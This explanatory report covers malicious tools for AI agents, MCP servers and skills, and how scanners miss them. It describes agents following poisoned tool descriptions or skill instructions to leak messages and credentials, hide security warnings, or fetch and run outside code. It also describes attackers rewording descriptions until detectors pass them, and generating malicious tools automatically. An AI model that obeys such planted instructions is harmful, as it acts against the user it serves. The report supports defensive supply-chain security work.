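# Detecting malicious tools for AI agents, and what missed detections mean for supply-chain security

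## Agent tools, the registries that distribute them, and how a tool can be malicious

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching files, sending messages or running code. The model only produces text, and the software around it carries out the actions through tools. Here, a tool is any third-party extension that an agent can call or follow, such as a program that queries a database or a written procedure for preparing invoices. Users find tools in registries, which are sites or services that list tools for installation, whether or not the registry checks them.

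Some of these tools are malicious, meaning that someone built or altered them to harm users. A malicious tool can copy passwords, delete files or make the agent act against its user's interests. Registries and companies try to catch such tools with scanners, which are programs that inspect a tool and report whether it looks malicious. Scanners sometimes miss a malicious tool, which may then reach every user who relies on the scan result. Missed detections are therefore a problem for supply-chain security, the protection of software against harm from components other people wrote.

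Most agent tools are either MCP servers or skills. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent loads and follows. The folder has a main file named SKILL.md and often includes scripts. Skills first appeared in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in October 2025, and several other coding agents now support them.

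### From publication to use

A developer who writes a calculator so that agents can do reliable arithmetic first has to get it listed. For an MCP server, one route is the official MCP Registry, an open catalogue of public servers that Model Context Protocol (2025) launched in preview in September 2025. The registry stores a description of each server and a pointer to its program, which is hosted elsewhere, for example on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Skills may be listed without being submitted. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two large skill registries that build their listings mainly by crawling public code repositories, and neither vetted the skills it listed.

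A user then finds the calculator and installs it, usually based on its name and description. The agent's client, the software that connects it to the MCP server, requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The client adds these to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it decides what to do next. When the user asks for the total of some invoices, the model compares the request with the descriptions, picks the calculator and writes the inputs. The server runs the code and returns a result, which also enters the context and can influence the next step.

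Model Context Protocol (2026), the specification published in July, describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can discover and call them by itself. It recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call, but client developers can ignore this. Even if they follow it, a confirmation prompt for the calculator shows the user a tool name and perhaps some numbers, but not the tool's code.

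A tool that runs on the user's machine can also do much of what the agent can do there. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia et al., 2026) notes that agents often keep their memory, their reference documents and the user's credentials in ordinary files that the tool can access. The tool receives only the inputs the agent passes to it and does not automatically see the conversation between user and agent. A calculator tool, for example, receives two numbers and an operation, but it can also read the file that holds the user's passwords.

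### Where the code runs and what a reviewer can see

Liu and colleagues distinguish skills, which run on the user's machine, from MCP code, which they describe as running on separately administered servers, but only some MCP servers run that way. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that users also download local MCP servers and run them on the same machine as the client, possibly with direct access to the whole system. Skills, local MCP servers and remote MCP servers are therefore three separate cases for vetting.

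| | Skill | Local MCP server | Remote MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | On the user's machine, when the agent runs a script | On the user's machine, as a separate program | On the operator's machine |
| What the agent reads | Name and description at startup, full instructions on activation, other files as needed | Tool names, descriptions, schemas and results | Tool names, descriptions, schemas and results |
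| What a reviewer can inspect | Every file in the folder | The downloaded program, with or without readable source code | The tool list and the answers to test calls |

Reviewers can see less of a remote server than of any other kind of tool. Hu and colleagues note that static analysis, which inspects a tool's text or code without running it, cannot examine the code of a tool that its developer offers only as a black box over the network. The operator can also replace that code at any time. But a remote calculator cannot directly open files on the user's disk. It relies on what the agent sends it and on any accounts the user connects to it.

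One rule in the Model Context Protocol specification should help reviewers. A server's tool list may change over time, but it must not vary between connections except according to the caller's authorisation. A reviewer and a user with the same permissions should therefore see the same list at the same time, although a dishonest operator has no reason to follow the rule. The specification also requires clients to treat annotations, the optional labels in which a developer describes how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

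Skills are easier to collect, since a reviewer can open the whole folder, but harder to read, since the important part may be several pages of free-form prose. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, an agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup (roughly 100 tokens per skill, a token being a word or part of one). It loads the full SKILL.md file once it decides to use the skill, and opens scripts or reference documents only when a task calls for them. A reviewer who reads only the description therefore sees the text that leads the agent to choose the skill, but not the instructions the agent will then follow.

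### Three places where harm can sit

A tool can be malicious because of the text that the agent reads, the tool's code, or content that the tool fetches later. A calculator can be malicious in any of these ways and still add correctly.

The calculator's description states that the tool adds and multiplies, but it also contains an instruction for the agent to hand over a private file along with the numbers. This is tool poisoning, which means placing instructions in a tool's description that make the agent act against its user. It is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that a model will read so that the model treats the text as an instruction. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness to the shared context, where user requests, tool descriptions and tool results arrive together and the model may fail to separate instructions from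 information.

Hu and colleagues give three conditions for a successful attack: a user installs the tool, the agent selects it, and the code contains the harmful behaviour. A poisoned description can do without the last two. It enters the context when the client lists the server's tools, before the agent has called anything, and it can change how the agent uses other tools. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recounts a demonstration of this kind. Researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server at the same time. The malicious server's descriptions led the agent to expose WhatsApp messages through the trusted connection, without the user's approval. (The researchers' server also showed a harmless description at installation and switched it later, a problem of its own for anyone who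 reviews a tool only once.)

The second version of the calculator has an accurate description of what it calculates, but its code also does something the description leaves out. It returns the right sum and copies the user's credentials to a stranger. A Trojan tool is one that does its advertised job and a hidden harmful one. Liu and colleagues found a real example in a published skill called math-calculator. It was described as an ordinary calculator, but its script opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the user's machine. A calculator can return correct answers while doing any of the 13 harmful behaviours in Hu and colleagues' taxonomy, which besides theft include inserting false records into an agent's memory, encrypting its files, and occupying the processor so that the agent slows down.

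The third version may be harmless when it is reviewed. It converts currencies as well as adding numbers, so it downloads exchange rates whenever it runs. Whoever controls the source of the rates can later send a program instead, or text that the agent will read as an instruction. The reviewer sees a download that a legitimate currency converter would also make.

These places overlap in practice. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 separate problems in the 157 malicious skills they confirmed. The most common, with 159 instances, was downloading and running outside code. Of the 632 problems, 532 were in SKILL.md files and 100 were elsewhere, so at least 59 of the 159 instances must have been written instructions for the agent to fetch and run the code. A scanner that reads only scripts would miss them. It is uncertain how typical this is, because a single actor working from templates produced 54.1%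 of the confirmed skills, which strongly affects the totals.

### Malicious, vulnerable and merely powerful tools

A vulnerable tool contains an accidental flaw that someone else could exploit. Suppose the calculator's developer carelessly lets it run any input as a command. An attacker who can influence the input, perhaps through a web page that the agent reads, could then take over the machine. Wang and colleagues describe real MCP servers that have this kind of flaw because they pass inputs from a model straight into functions that execute commands.

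A tool that is powerful but not malicious does sensitive things because its job requires them. Password managers read credentials, backup programs copy files to distant machines, and the programs security testers use to probe networks look much like an attacker's. Such a tool can still be a bad choice for a given user. The NSA criticises the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, because its users give it blanket access to both public and private repositories. The criticism is about excessive permissions and doesn't imply bad intent by the developer.

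A registry should remove a malicious tool and check the publisher's other uploads, whereas a vulnerable tool needs a repair and a powerful one needs limits. These cases are hard for scanners to tell apart because the visible evidence is often the same. For example, code that reads an environment variable (a setting that programs on the same machine can look up, often used to store access keys) may be loading its ordinary configuration or stealing a key.

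Liu and colleagues ran suspicious skills in isolation, and 762 of them triggered at least one warning sign. Two researchers then independently compared each skill's documented purpose with its observed behaviour, and counted it as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the 605 unconfirmed skills were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as credential managers. A smaller number contained dormant or incomplete code that did nothing harmful during observation, and these may still be unsafe.

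### What carries over from npm and PyPI

Software developers have faced a similar problem for years, because almost anyone can publish a package on npm or its Python counterpart, PyPI, and attackers use both to distribute malicious ones. Liu and colleagues cite research in which 74.8% of malicious PyPI packages reached end users. Many agent tools are also packages. In its *Research Briefing*, the cloud-security company Wiz describes installing a local MCP server as "basically the same security model as package managers", because either way the user runs a stranger's code.

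Many of the older defences therefore still apply. Reviewers can search code for known malicious patterns, run it in isolation, and use a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) to confirm that a download matches the reviewed version. The older weaknesses also remain, including packages that imitate a trusted name. The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry verifies that a publisher controls the relevant GitHub account or domain, but leaves security scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that reuse its catalogue.

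Hu and colleagues regard malicious tools as fundamentally different from traditional malware because an agent runs a malicious tool as a normal part of its work, while traditional malware often breaks into a machine through a flaw. The contrast is fair for malware that exploits flaws, but weaker for a malicious npm package, which also runs because somebody chose to install it.

The larger change is that written prose can now direct the program. A misleading README file in an ordinary package may fool a person, but the computer does not act on it, whereas an agent acts on SKILL.md and on tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues argue that this moves the attack from code execution to language interpretation, where signatures and hashes offer much less protection. A hash can prove that a description has not changed since the review, but it cannot show what a model will do after reading it, and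 two models may do different things. Some of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed also told the agent to suppress security warnings, the user's last safeguard. Ordinary packages have no equivalent to such instructions.

### Counting a scanner's mistakes

A scanner can miss a malicious tool or flag a safe one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Consider a hypothetical registry of 1,000 tools, 20 of which are malicious.

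| | Scanner flags the tool | Scanner passes the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool | 15 | 5 |
| Harmless tool | 49 | 931 |

The miss rate, usually called the false negative rate in research papers, is the share of malicious tools that the scanner passes (5 out of 20, or 25%). The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless tools that it flags (49 out of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged tools that are malicious (15 out of 64, or about 23%). The scanner classifies 946 of the 1,000 tools correctly, an accuracy of 94.6%, even though it misses a quarter of the malicious tools and more than three in four of its warnings are false.

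The first two rates each describe one row of the table. Precision combines the rows, so it also depends on the base rate, the share of all tools in the registry that are malicious (2% here). The same scanner would have a different precision in a registry with a different base rate. All three rates also depend on how the tools were sorted into rows. For a scanner meant to detect malicious tools, a vulnerable calculator and a legitimate password manager both belong in the bottom row. A study that puts them in the top row is not measuring detection of malicious tools alone, so its rates are not comparable.

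### The order of vetting

Vetting usually starts with static analysis, which is the easiest step. A reviewer reads the tool's description and instructions for text that would misdirect an agent, then analyses the code if it is available. The next step is dynamic analysis, which means running the tool in an isolated environment and recording what it does, such as which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. The registry or company has to decide how much suspicion is enough to block a tool, given how many false alarms its staff can handle, and it should test the whole screening process on tools it already knows to be malicious or safe. After a tool passes, its updates need to be controlled because approval covers only the version that was examined. Its access to files, accounts and network addresses also needs to be limited in case the approval was a mistake. The choice of source affects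 all of this, since some registries screen their listings and others do very little screening. Under the moderation policy for the official Model Context Protocol registry, consumers should "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

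## Checking tool descriptions and written instructions

A tool's text is the easiest part to check because a reviewer only needs a copy of it. Most of the problems that Liu, Chen and colleagues labelled in malicious skills were in this text, specifically in SKILL.md files.

### How well poisoned descriptions work

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often a poisoned description makes an agent misuse other tools. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 genuine tools and, for each test, added one poisoned tool to the list that the agent reads. The agent then received an ordinary request, such as creating a file or sending an email. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used one of the server's legitimate tools to carry out the harmful action. (The abstract gives 1,348 test cases, but the paper's own breakdown adds up to 1,497.)

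In 725 of the cases, the poisoned description gave a supposed rule that changed a detail of the call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. This succeeded most often, 46.7% of the time on average. Another 548 cases used a similar rule to make the agent take an extra, harmful step during an ordinary task, which succeeded 26.7% of the time. In the remaining 224, the poisoned tool imitated a common function, and a request for that function triggered the attack, which succeeded 36.7% of the time. Wang, Gao and colleagues think a changed detail is harder for the agent to notice because the agent still calls the tool that the user's request requires.

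Across 20 model settings, the attack's average success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Agents almost never recognised the attack. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the planted text. More capable settings were often more vulnerable. Turning on reasoning mode in the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 raised the success rate from 23.7% to 58.5%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better or worse, but a registry cannot choose which model its users run.

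In a side experiment, Wang, Gao and colleagues added stock prompt-injection phrases to the poisoned descriptions, such as emphasis markers and orders to disregard earlier instructions. The two versions they tried raised the average attack success rate by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the emphasis marker reduced the success rate, from 42.2% to 9.3% in one type of attack. An attacker can therefore leave out the phrases that a scanner is most likely to look for with little loss of success.

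### Four methods of checking text

The simplest method uses a set of rules, each written as a regular expression, which is a pattern that matches a family of phrases, such as "must" or "should" followed by "call this tool". The scanner connects to the server, downloads the tool list and compares every description and schema with the rules. This takes almost no computation and gives the same result each time. But the rules ignore context, and they miss phrases that the rules' writers did not anticipate.

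A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that developers train on labelled examples to score how closely a text resembles an attack. It can catch rewordings that no rule covers, and it uses little enough compute to run on every tool. However, it may give a low score to an attack unlike its training examples, and the score doesn't measure whether an instruction makes sense for a particular tool.

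A language model can also act as a judge. The scanner sends it the text and asks whether the tool shows malicious intent, and the model returns a verdict, often with reasons. This is the most flexible of these methods because the model can follow meaning across several sentences, but the cost rises with the length and number of texts. The verdict on the same text can also differ from one run to the next. The attacker wrote the text, so a plausible explanation in it may change the verdict, as has happened with some marketplace scanners.

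The newest method examines a language model's attention weights rather than prompting the model for a judgment. The model computes these weights as it processes text, and they determine how much each piece of text influences the processing of another. A scanner can run a tool's text through a small model and find the passages that receive the most attention. This can detect an influential instruction even if it contains no suspicious words. The method requires access to the model's internal values, and a separate check must determine whether the passages it finds are harmful.

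Most scanners combine several methods. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) describes three built for MCP. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan uses keyword rules and prompts to a language model. MCP-Shield builds on mcp-scan and can add a language model as a judge, by default Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. MCP-Guard (a different work from the *MCPGuard* paper) applies keyword rules and then a trained classifier. It calls a language model only if the classifier's score is below a set threshold, which saves money on the clearest cases.

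### Honest tools give orders too

Cankurt (2026), in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, ran Cisco's mcp-scanner, a separate program from mcp-scan, on 33 real servers with 433 tools. The pattern rules in mcp-scanner raised 27 flags. Eight were for prompt injection, but all eight descriptions only told the agent to call one tool before another, which is how developers document tools that depend on each other. Another rule flagged a browser tool because its description mentioned script tags, but only to explain that the tool removes them.

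Cankurt judged six of the 27 flags to be genuine concerns, though the audit elsewhere lists one of the six as a false positive. Even these six concerned powerful functions, such as searching a disk or running any database command, and Cankurt does not accuse the developers of malice. The audit's "false positive rate" of about 78% is the share of flags that were wrong. The false alarm rate was at most about 5%, or 21 wrong flags over 433 tools. The audit was one person's review of a small sample.

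More sophisticated detectors can have the same problem. Dai and colleagues tried PromptLocate, a recent prompt-injection detector, on tool descriptions, and it flagged every harmless one. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) reports a similarly poor result for Attention Tracker, which looks for text that draws a model's attention away from the user's instruction. It scored 0.564 on skills, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of malicious from harmless.

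Both detectors worked as intended. Most defences against prompt injection assume that trusted instructions and untrusted data come from separate sources. A web page or an email should not contain instructions for the agent, so finding one there is a warning sign. But a tool description has to tell the agent when and how to use the tool, and a skill consists almost entirely of instructions, so the scanner has to find the malicious instruction among many legitimate ones.

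### Paraphrase and persuasion

In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built malicious servers covering 12 kinds of attack and tested existing scanners on them. According to Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile*, one of two open-source scanners caught four of the 120 servers, a miss rate of 96.7%. The other caught most of the servers with obviously malicious code or configuration but missed deceptive text, false metadata and subtle manipulation in prompts and outputs.

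Zhao and colleagues put malicious content in every part of a server, including its startup code, configuration and returned results. A scanner that reads only descriptions cannot see much of that content, so the 96.7% is not a miss rate for poisoned descriptions. The result is still bad for anyone who treats a clean scan as approval of the whole server. The better scanner's misses reveal more about detecting malicious text, because it did badly on deceptive wording.

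Attackers can also rewrite a description until it passes. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this on 548 of the *MCPTox* cases, revising each poisoned description using feedback from two models, one acting as the detector and the other as the agent under attack. The detection rate fell to as little as 0.3%, while the attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 48.2% with handwritten descriptions to 84.2%. These are the attacker's best results. Some agents resisted far better, and the attack succeeded only 7.4% of the time against the smallest version of Qwen3 without reasoning. Still, the study shows that rewording can remove whatever triggered a detector while keeping the description's intended effect. A scanner that anyone can query without limit gives attackers the same kind of feedback.

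*Spoofing the Toolbox* examines a different problem, in which the description contains no harmful instruction at all. The attacker offers a tool that does the same job as an honest one and words its description so that agents prefer it. Once an agent picks the tool, its code can do the hidden harm. Dai and colleagues compared five ways of writing such descriptions and ran five detectors on the results. These are the detection rates on TSABench, a set they built from 144 tools on real MCP servers:

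| Kind of description | mcp-scan | MCP-Shield | MCP-Guard | Judge looking for suspicious intent | Judge looking for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous emphasis marker | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.25% | 90.1% |
| Explicit order to choose the tool | 2.12% | 0% | 0% | 8.51% | 85.3% |
| Advertising language | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Automatic refinement for appeal | 0% | 2.12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
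| Automatic refinement for appeal and natural wording | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.25% | 0% |

The perfect scores in the first row show only that the scanners react to an emphasis marker. The descriptions were copies of honest ones with the marker placed around them, so an honest developer who used the same marker would presumably set off the scanners too. The second row is better evidence for using judges. The three MCP scanners missed almost every description that contained an explicit order, but one of the judges caught most of them with a suitable prompt. The other judge, with a different prompt, caught very few, so including a language model doesn't by itself make a scanner reliable.

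The descriptions in the last row were the most effective at getting agents to choose the spoofed tool. On TSABench, the model that Dai and colleagues had used to refine the descriptions chose the spoofed tool in 88.65% of tests, and GPT-5, which they had not used for refining, chose it in 92.13%. On a second benchmark, MCP-Guard detected 6.36% of these descriptions, the highest rate among the five detectors. Dai and colleagues do not give the detectors' false alarm rates, so it isn't clear whether even that rate is better than chance.

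People did no better than the scanners. Twenty participants ranked sets of six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The refined descriptions had an average rank of 4.00 and the honest ones 4.03. Participants found the emphasis markers and explicit orders significantly more suspicious. A group of 20 is too small to rule out a slight difference, but the results suggest that showing users a description before they approve a call helps mainly against crude attacks.

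It is debatable whether a text scanner should flag these descriptions at all. Honest developers also want agents to choose their tools and call them reliable or precise, so a rule strict enough to block such language would block ordinary marketing. The description leaves out what makes the tool malicious, and a scanner that reads only the description has nothing to compare it with.

### Skills in which the agent writes the harmful code

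Another check can still find the harmful code in a spoofed tool, but Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, tested skills that contain none. These skills describe the attacker's goal as a routine requirement, written like a compliance rule or a system monitoring guide. While working on an ordinary task, the agent reads the requirement, writes a program to meet it and runs that program with the permissions it already has. This program is the harmful code, and the agent creates it on the user's machine after the skill has passed every check.

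Liu, Hu and colleagues wrote 12 of these skills and paired each with 50 harmless tasks. They ran the tests on three agent programs (OpenClaw, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex) with three models. Half the skills tried to make the agent send out secrets such as access keys. They fully succeeded in 62.11% of tests with GPT-5.4 mini and 36.00% with MiniMax-M2.7, averaged over the three programs. The other half tried to make the agent download and run outside code, and fully succeeded in 30.56% of tests with GPT-5.4 mini and 64.44% with MiniMax-M2.7.

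The paper argues from the first set of figures that highly capable and heavily aligned models are more vulnerable, because they are better at working out what an abstract rule requires and more inclined to follow it. The reversal in the second set weakens that claim, and three models are too few to confirm or reject it. Success rates also depended heavily on the agent program. With a third model, GLM-5, attempts to run outside code succeeded in 52.30% of tests on OpenClaw but only 2.67% on Claude Code.

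Liu, Hu and colleagues tested detection with SkillScan, which applies pattern rules and analyses code structure, and LLM Guard, a collection of classifiers. They compared the payload-less skills, which contain no code, with two older kinds of attack that carry explicit code in scripts or in the documentation. SkillScan flagged 62.00% and 91.61% of the older attacks, and LLM Guard flagged 96.00% and 99.81%. Neither flagged any of the 12 payload-less skills. LLM Guard did flag some later versions that the team produced by automatic rewriting, when the rewriting had put code-like text back in, so the scanners were evidently responding to code.

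Twelve skills are a small sample. A scanner that catches one in five such skills on average would miss all 12 about 7% of the time. More importantly, neither scanner used a general language model as a judge, so the study doesn't show that a judge would fail. A judge might sometimes succeed. In one refused test, the agent's own model flagged the skill's instructions to fetch and run unknown code as a known attack pattern and stopped. A judge given the same text might reach the same conclusion before anyone installs the skill.

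### Finding the passage that matters

A judge that reads a long skill may overlook a harmful sentence among pages of ordinary documentation. To address this, Etteib and colleagues designed a detector called Locate-and-Judge. It splits a skill into passages, such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code, and has a small language model read the whole text. The detector prompts this model to understand which instructions govern the agent's behaviour, rather than to decide whether the skill is malicious. It then uses only the model's attention weights, not its answer.

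The detector scores each token by the average attention it receives from the end of the prompt, across all attention heads (units that compute attention in parallel) in the model's last four layers. A passage's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. The detector sends the five highest-scoring passages, with a little surrounding text, to a larger model that acts as the judge. If the judge's score for any of them exceeds a fixed threshold, the detector flags the skill.

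A planted instruction only works if it influences the model, so the design assumes it will draw attention even among honest instructions. The planted passage doesn't have to rank first. In the laboratory test, it ranked first in only 19% of malicious skills, but was among the top five in 86% and the top ten in 95%. Counting suspicious keywords also reached 86% with five passages, but went no higher with ten because a passage without any keyword never becomes a candidate.

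Detecting malicious skills worked much less well than locating the planted passages. The test set had 21 malicious skills, and the detector caught 11 of them (52.4%) with no false alarms among 120 harmless skills. A strict set of pattern rules caught four. The same judge without the attention step caught ten, so the attention step added only one detection in this test. Etteib and colleagues attribute most of the misses to the judge, which received the planted passage but classified it as harmless. They had also set the threshold high to avoid false alarms, which makes misses more likely.

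They then scanned 134,934 skills from three public marketplaces. Sending five passages per skill to the judge cost an estimated $34, against $76 for the full text. The abstract claims an order-of-magnitude saving, but the measured reduction in text sent to the judge was only 2.84-fold. A registry could afford either sum, so the method's findings are a stronger argument for it than its savings. Reviewers confirmed 131 malicious skills and divided them into overt ones, whose purpose is stated openly (some have "stealer" in the title), and hidden ones, which are disguised as something useful.

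| Type of malicious skill | Confirmed | Found from selected passages | Found from full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 49 | 41 (84%) | 44 (90%) |
| Hidden | 82 | 68 (83%) | 37 (45%) |
| All | 131 | 109 (83%) | 81 (62%) |

The largest gap was in hidden skills that steal credentials. Reading the selected passages caught 89% of them, while reading the full text caught only 37%. Full-text reading was better at finding short installation commands that download malicious programs. Skills with such commands made up 13 of the 22 that only full-text reading found, and Locate-and-Judge missed them because it had not separated the command from the surrounding text. Etteib and colleagues suggest a second pass over the full text to catch these skills. The table supports using both methods, since each found skills that the other missed.

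These percentages do not give the miss rate for the marketplaces. The table includes only skills that at least one of the two methods flagged, so it omits any malicious skill that both missed. The laboratory miss rate of about 48% is worse, but it comes from a set in which the researchers knew all the malicious skills. A comparison with two existing products has a similar bias, because its reviewed sample came from skills that the researchers' own methods had flagged. In that sample, Locate-and-Judge found 62 of 65 malicious skills, while SkillSpector found 13 and Cisco's Skill Scanner found ten. Locate-and-Judge also flagged seven of the 13 harmless skills, while SkillSpector flagged one and Cisco's scanner flagged none.

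Deciding whether a skill is malicious is hard even for people who can read all of it. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and could not agree on 121 of them. They agreed that 131 were malicious and 27 were false alarms, and classed another 80 as offensive security tools that do not attack their own user. The reported precision of 83% covers only the 158 skills they agreed were malicious or false alarms. Confirmed malicious skills made up about 36% of all 359. Many of the false alarms were skills about security, including some that warn users about malware.

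### Comparing the text with something else

Several proposed defences compare a tool's text with other evidence. Liu, Hu and colleagues suggest that developers declare in advance which network addresses and files a skill may use. A separate language model would then read SKILL.md, work out what the skill would make an agent do, and block the skill if those actions went beyond the declaration. This approach suits payload-less skills because it checks the agent's resulting actions instead of looking for malicious code, but Liu, Hu and colleagues have not tested it. A dishonest developer could make the declaration broad enough to cover the attack.

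Wang, Gao and colleagues recommend checking each proposed tool call against the user's original request before running it. This could catch a changed email recipient, which a scan of the tool's description might miss. They also suggest removing suspicious commands from descriptions when a user connects a server. However, Cankurt found instructions in honest servers about which tool to call first. Strict filtering would remove these instructions and could break those tools. *MCPTox* does not test either measure.

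Weibo Zhao, a co-author of the 120-server study, told Help Net Security that scanners should check whether a server's description matches what its code does. This check would address the spoofed tools in Dai and colleagues' study, whose code would do something extra that their ordinary descriptions don't mention. It would not work for a payload-less skill, which has no code to compare, or for a remote server whose code the reviewer cannot access. For other tools, its success depends on how reliably a scanner can determine what the code does.

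## Analysing a tool's code, and why generated malicious tools are missed

A tool's code can show harmful behaviour that its description leaves out, but a reviewer has to obtain the code first. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) counted 18,770 active servers in the official MCP Registry. Of these, 3,007 (16.0%) gave a remote address but neither a downloadable package nor a link to source code, so a code scanner can't check them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that even when a remote server's source code is available, it doesn't show how the operator has configured the live server or whether access controls work there.

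When the code is available, most scanners analyse it statically. They match it against known malware, search it for suspicious patterns, trace how data moves through it, or use a language model to review it.

### From signatures to language models

Antivirus companies collect malicious programs and derive signatures, which are fingerprints or characteristic fragments that identify the same program when it turns up again. VirusTotal, a service owned by Google, scans a submitted file with many antivirus products and lists the ones that flag it. A signature match is strong evidence that a file is malicious, because harmless files rarely match. But somebody has to find and report a malicious program before anyone can write a signature for it.

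Bandit and Semgrep search for suspicious constructions instead of known programs. They parse source code into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the program's structure, and compare it with a set of rules. A rule might match any call that executes text as a program, whatever the variables are named. Like the rules for text, these rules ignore context. Bandit's rules cover insecure habits in Python code. Semgrep handles many languages and applies whatever rules its user loads, including a public set from the security company Apiiro that targets malicious code.

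A pattern scanner also needs a parser for the tool's language. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of one static analyser on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The analyser flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it could not yet parse JavaScript properly. Anyone who saw only the clean results would have assumed those seven servers were safe.

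Taint analysis follows data through a program. The analyst defines sources, where untrusted or sensitive data enters, and sinks, where that data could do damage. The software marks data from a source as tainted, traces it through assignments and function calls, and warns if it reaches a sink without an adequate check. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with a real MCP server that downloads web pages. The agent supplies an address (the source), the server checks its format and passes it to a helper function, and the program connects to it (the sink). If the checks let a dangerous address through, anyone who can influence the agent's request may be able to make the server contact machines it should not. The page's content then goes back to the agent, so the analyser has to trace that path too.

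Much of the difficulty is finding where a tool's code begins. Hou and colleagues examined 200 projects by hand. In 54 of the 100 Python projects, a simple declaration marked each tool, but 44 of the 100 JavaScript and TypeScript projects sent calls through a general handler that chose the function to run. Their analyser, MCP-BiFlow, recognises 10 ways of publishing a tool and 16 ways of routing a call to it. It found 30 of 32 known flaws, far more than the four other analysers they tested. Across 15,452 public repositories, it reported possible flaws in 424 servers, and reviewers confirmed 118 unsafe paths in 87 of them.

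These flaws were accidental. Hou and colleagues assume an honest developer and an attacker who can only influence the data. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) applies taint analysis to the same kind of problem and reports previously unknown flaws in 67 servers, each of which now has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. An analyst can also use this technique to look for malice by treating the user's credential file as the source and an outgoing connection as the sink. This suits theft, but it helps much less with a tool that deletes a file or occupies the processor, because the harm doesn't depend on sensitive data reaching an outsider.

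A language model can judge a tool's code much as it judges text, usually with the tool's description alongside. Three products designed for agent tools work partly in this way. Tencent's A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard) adds a model's reasoning to traditional static analysis, and AntGroup's MCPScan adds it to taint analysis. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), Cisco's MCP Scanner combines a model's judgement with pattern rules and the company's own heuristics.

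A scanner's results depend on its settings as well as on the product. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a test of Cisco's scanner in offline mode. As in Cankurt's audit, the scanner only compared each server's advertised tool list with pattern rules, although the product can also review code. A registry that publishes a clean scan result should therefore state which checks the scan included.

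### A supply of new malicious tools

Scanners are hard to test because researchers have few malicious tools to test them on. Hu and colleagues at Duke University and the University of California, Berkeley, therefore built MalTool, which uses a coding model to generate malicious tools. They defined 13 harmful behaviours and grouped them by whether they compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability.

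| Property | Harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality (secrets stay secret) | Sending the tool's inputs to an outsider; saving the inputs in a local file for later theft; sending local files to an outsider; searching for stored credentials; using those credentials without permission |
| Integrity (data and programs stay correct) | Inserting false records into the agent's memory or reference documents; deleting local files; deleting database records; downloading an outsider's program |
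| Availability (the system keeps working) | Occupying the main processor; occupying the graphics processor (GPU); delaying the tool's response; encrypting files |

The coding model writes a function meant to carry out one of these behaviours, and a program called the verifier runs it in a controlled environment with fake files, credentials and servers. The verifier accepts the function only if the harm occurs. For example, a function for deleting files must remove a test file, and one for tying up the CPU must keep its usage above 90% for more than five seconds.

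The verifier also rejects functions that are too similar to earlier ones. It divides each function's syntax tree into fragments, ignoring variable names and fixed values, and counts how often each fragment occurs. For two functions A and B, the similarity is

J(A, B) = Σ min(Aₛ, Bₛ) / Σ max(Aₛ, Bₛ),

where Aₛ and Bₛ are the numbers of times that fragment s occurs in each function, and the sums run over all fragments. Identical structures score 1 and structures with nothing in common score 0. If a new function scores above 0.7 against any accepted function with the same behaviour, the system discards it and tries again. The accepted functions turned out much more varied than this limit requires, with an average similarity of about 0.15 between pairs.

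Every function the verifier accepted worked, whereas without it the share that worked ranged from 2% to 100%, depending on the model and the behaviour. The main experiments used three open models whose safety training other developers had removed or weakened. The original versions also produced every behaviour, needing an average of 2.9 attempts per accepted function, against 2.5 for the altered versions. Four commercial models also produced every behaviour, at an average cost per tool of 1.3 cents for GPT-4o and 3.3 cents for Claude Opus 4.6. Once scanners have a signature for a tool, an attacker can therefore replace it for a few cents.

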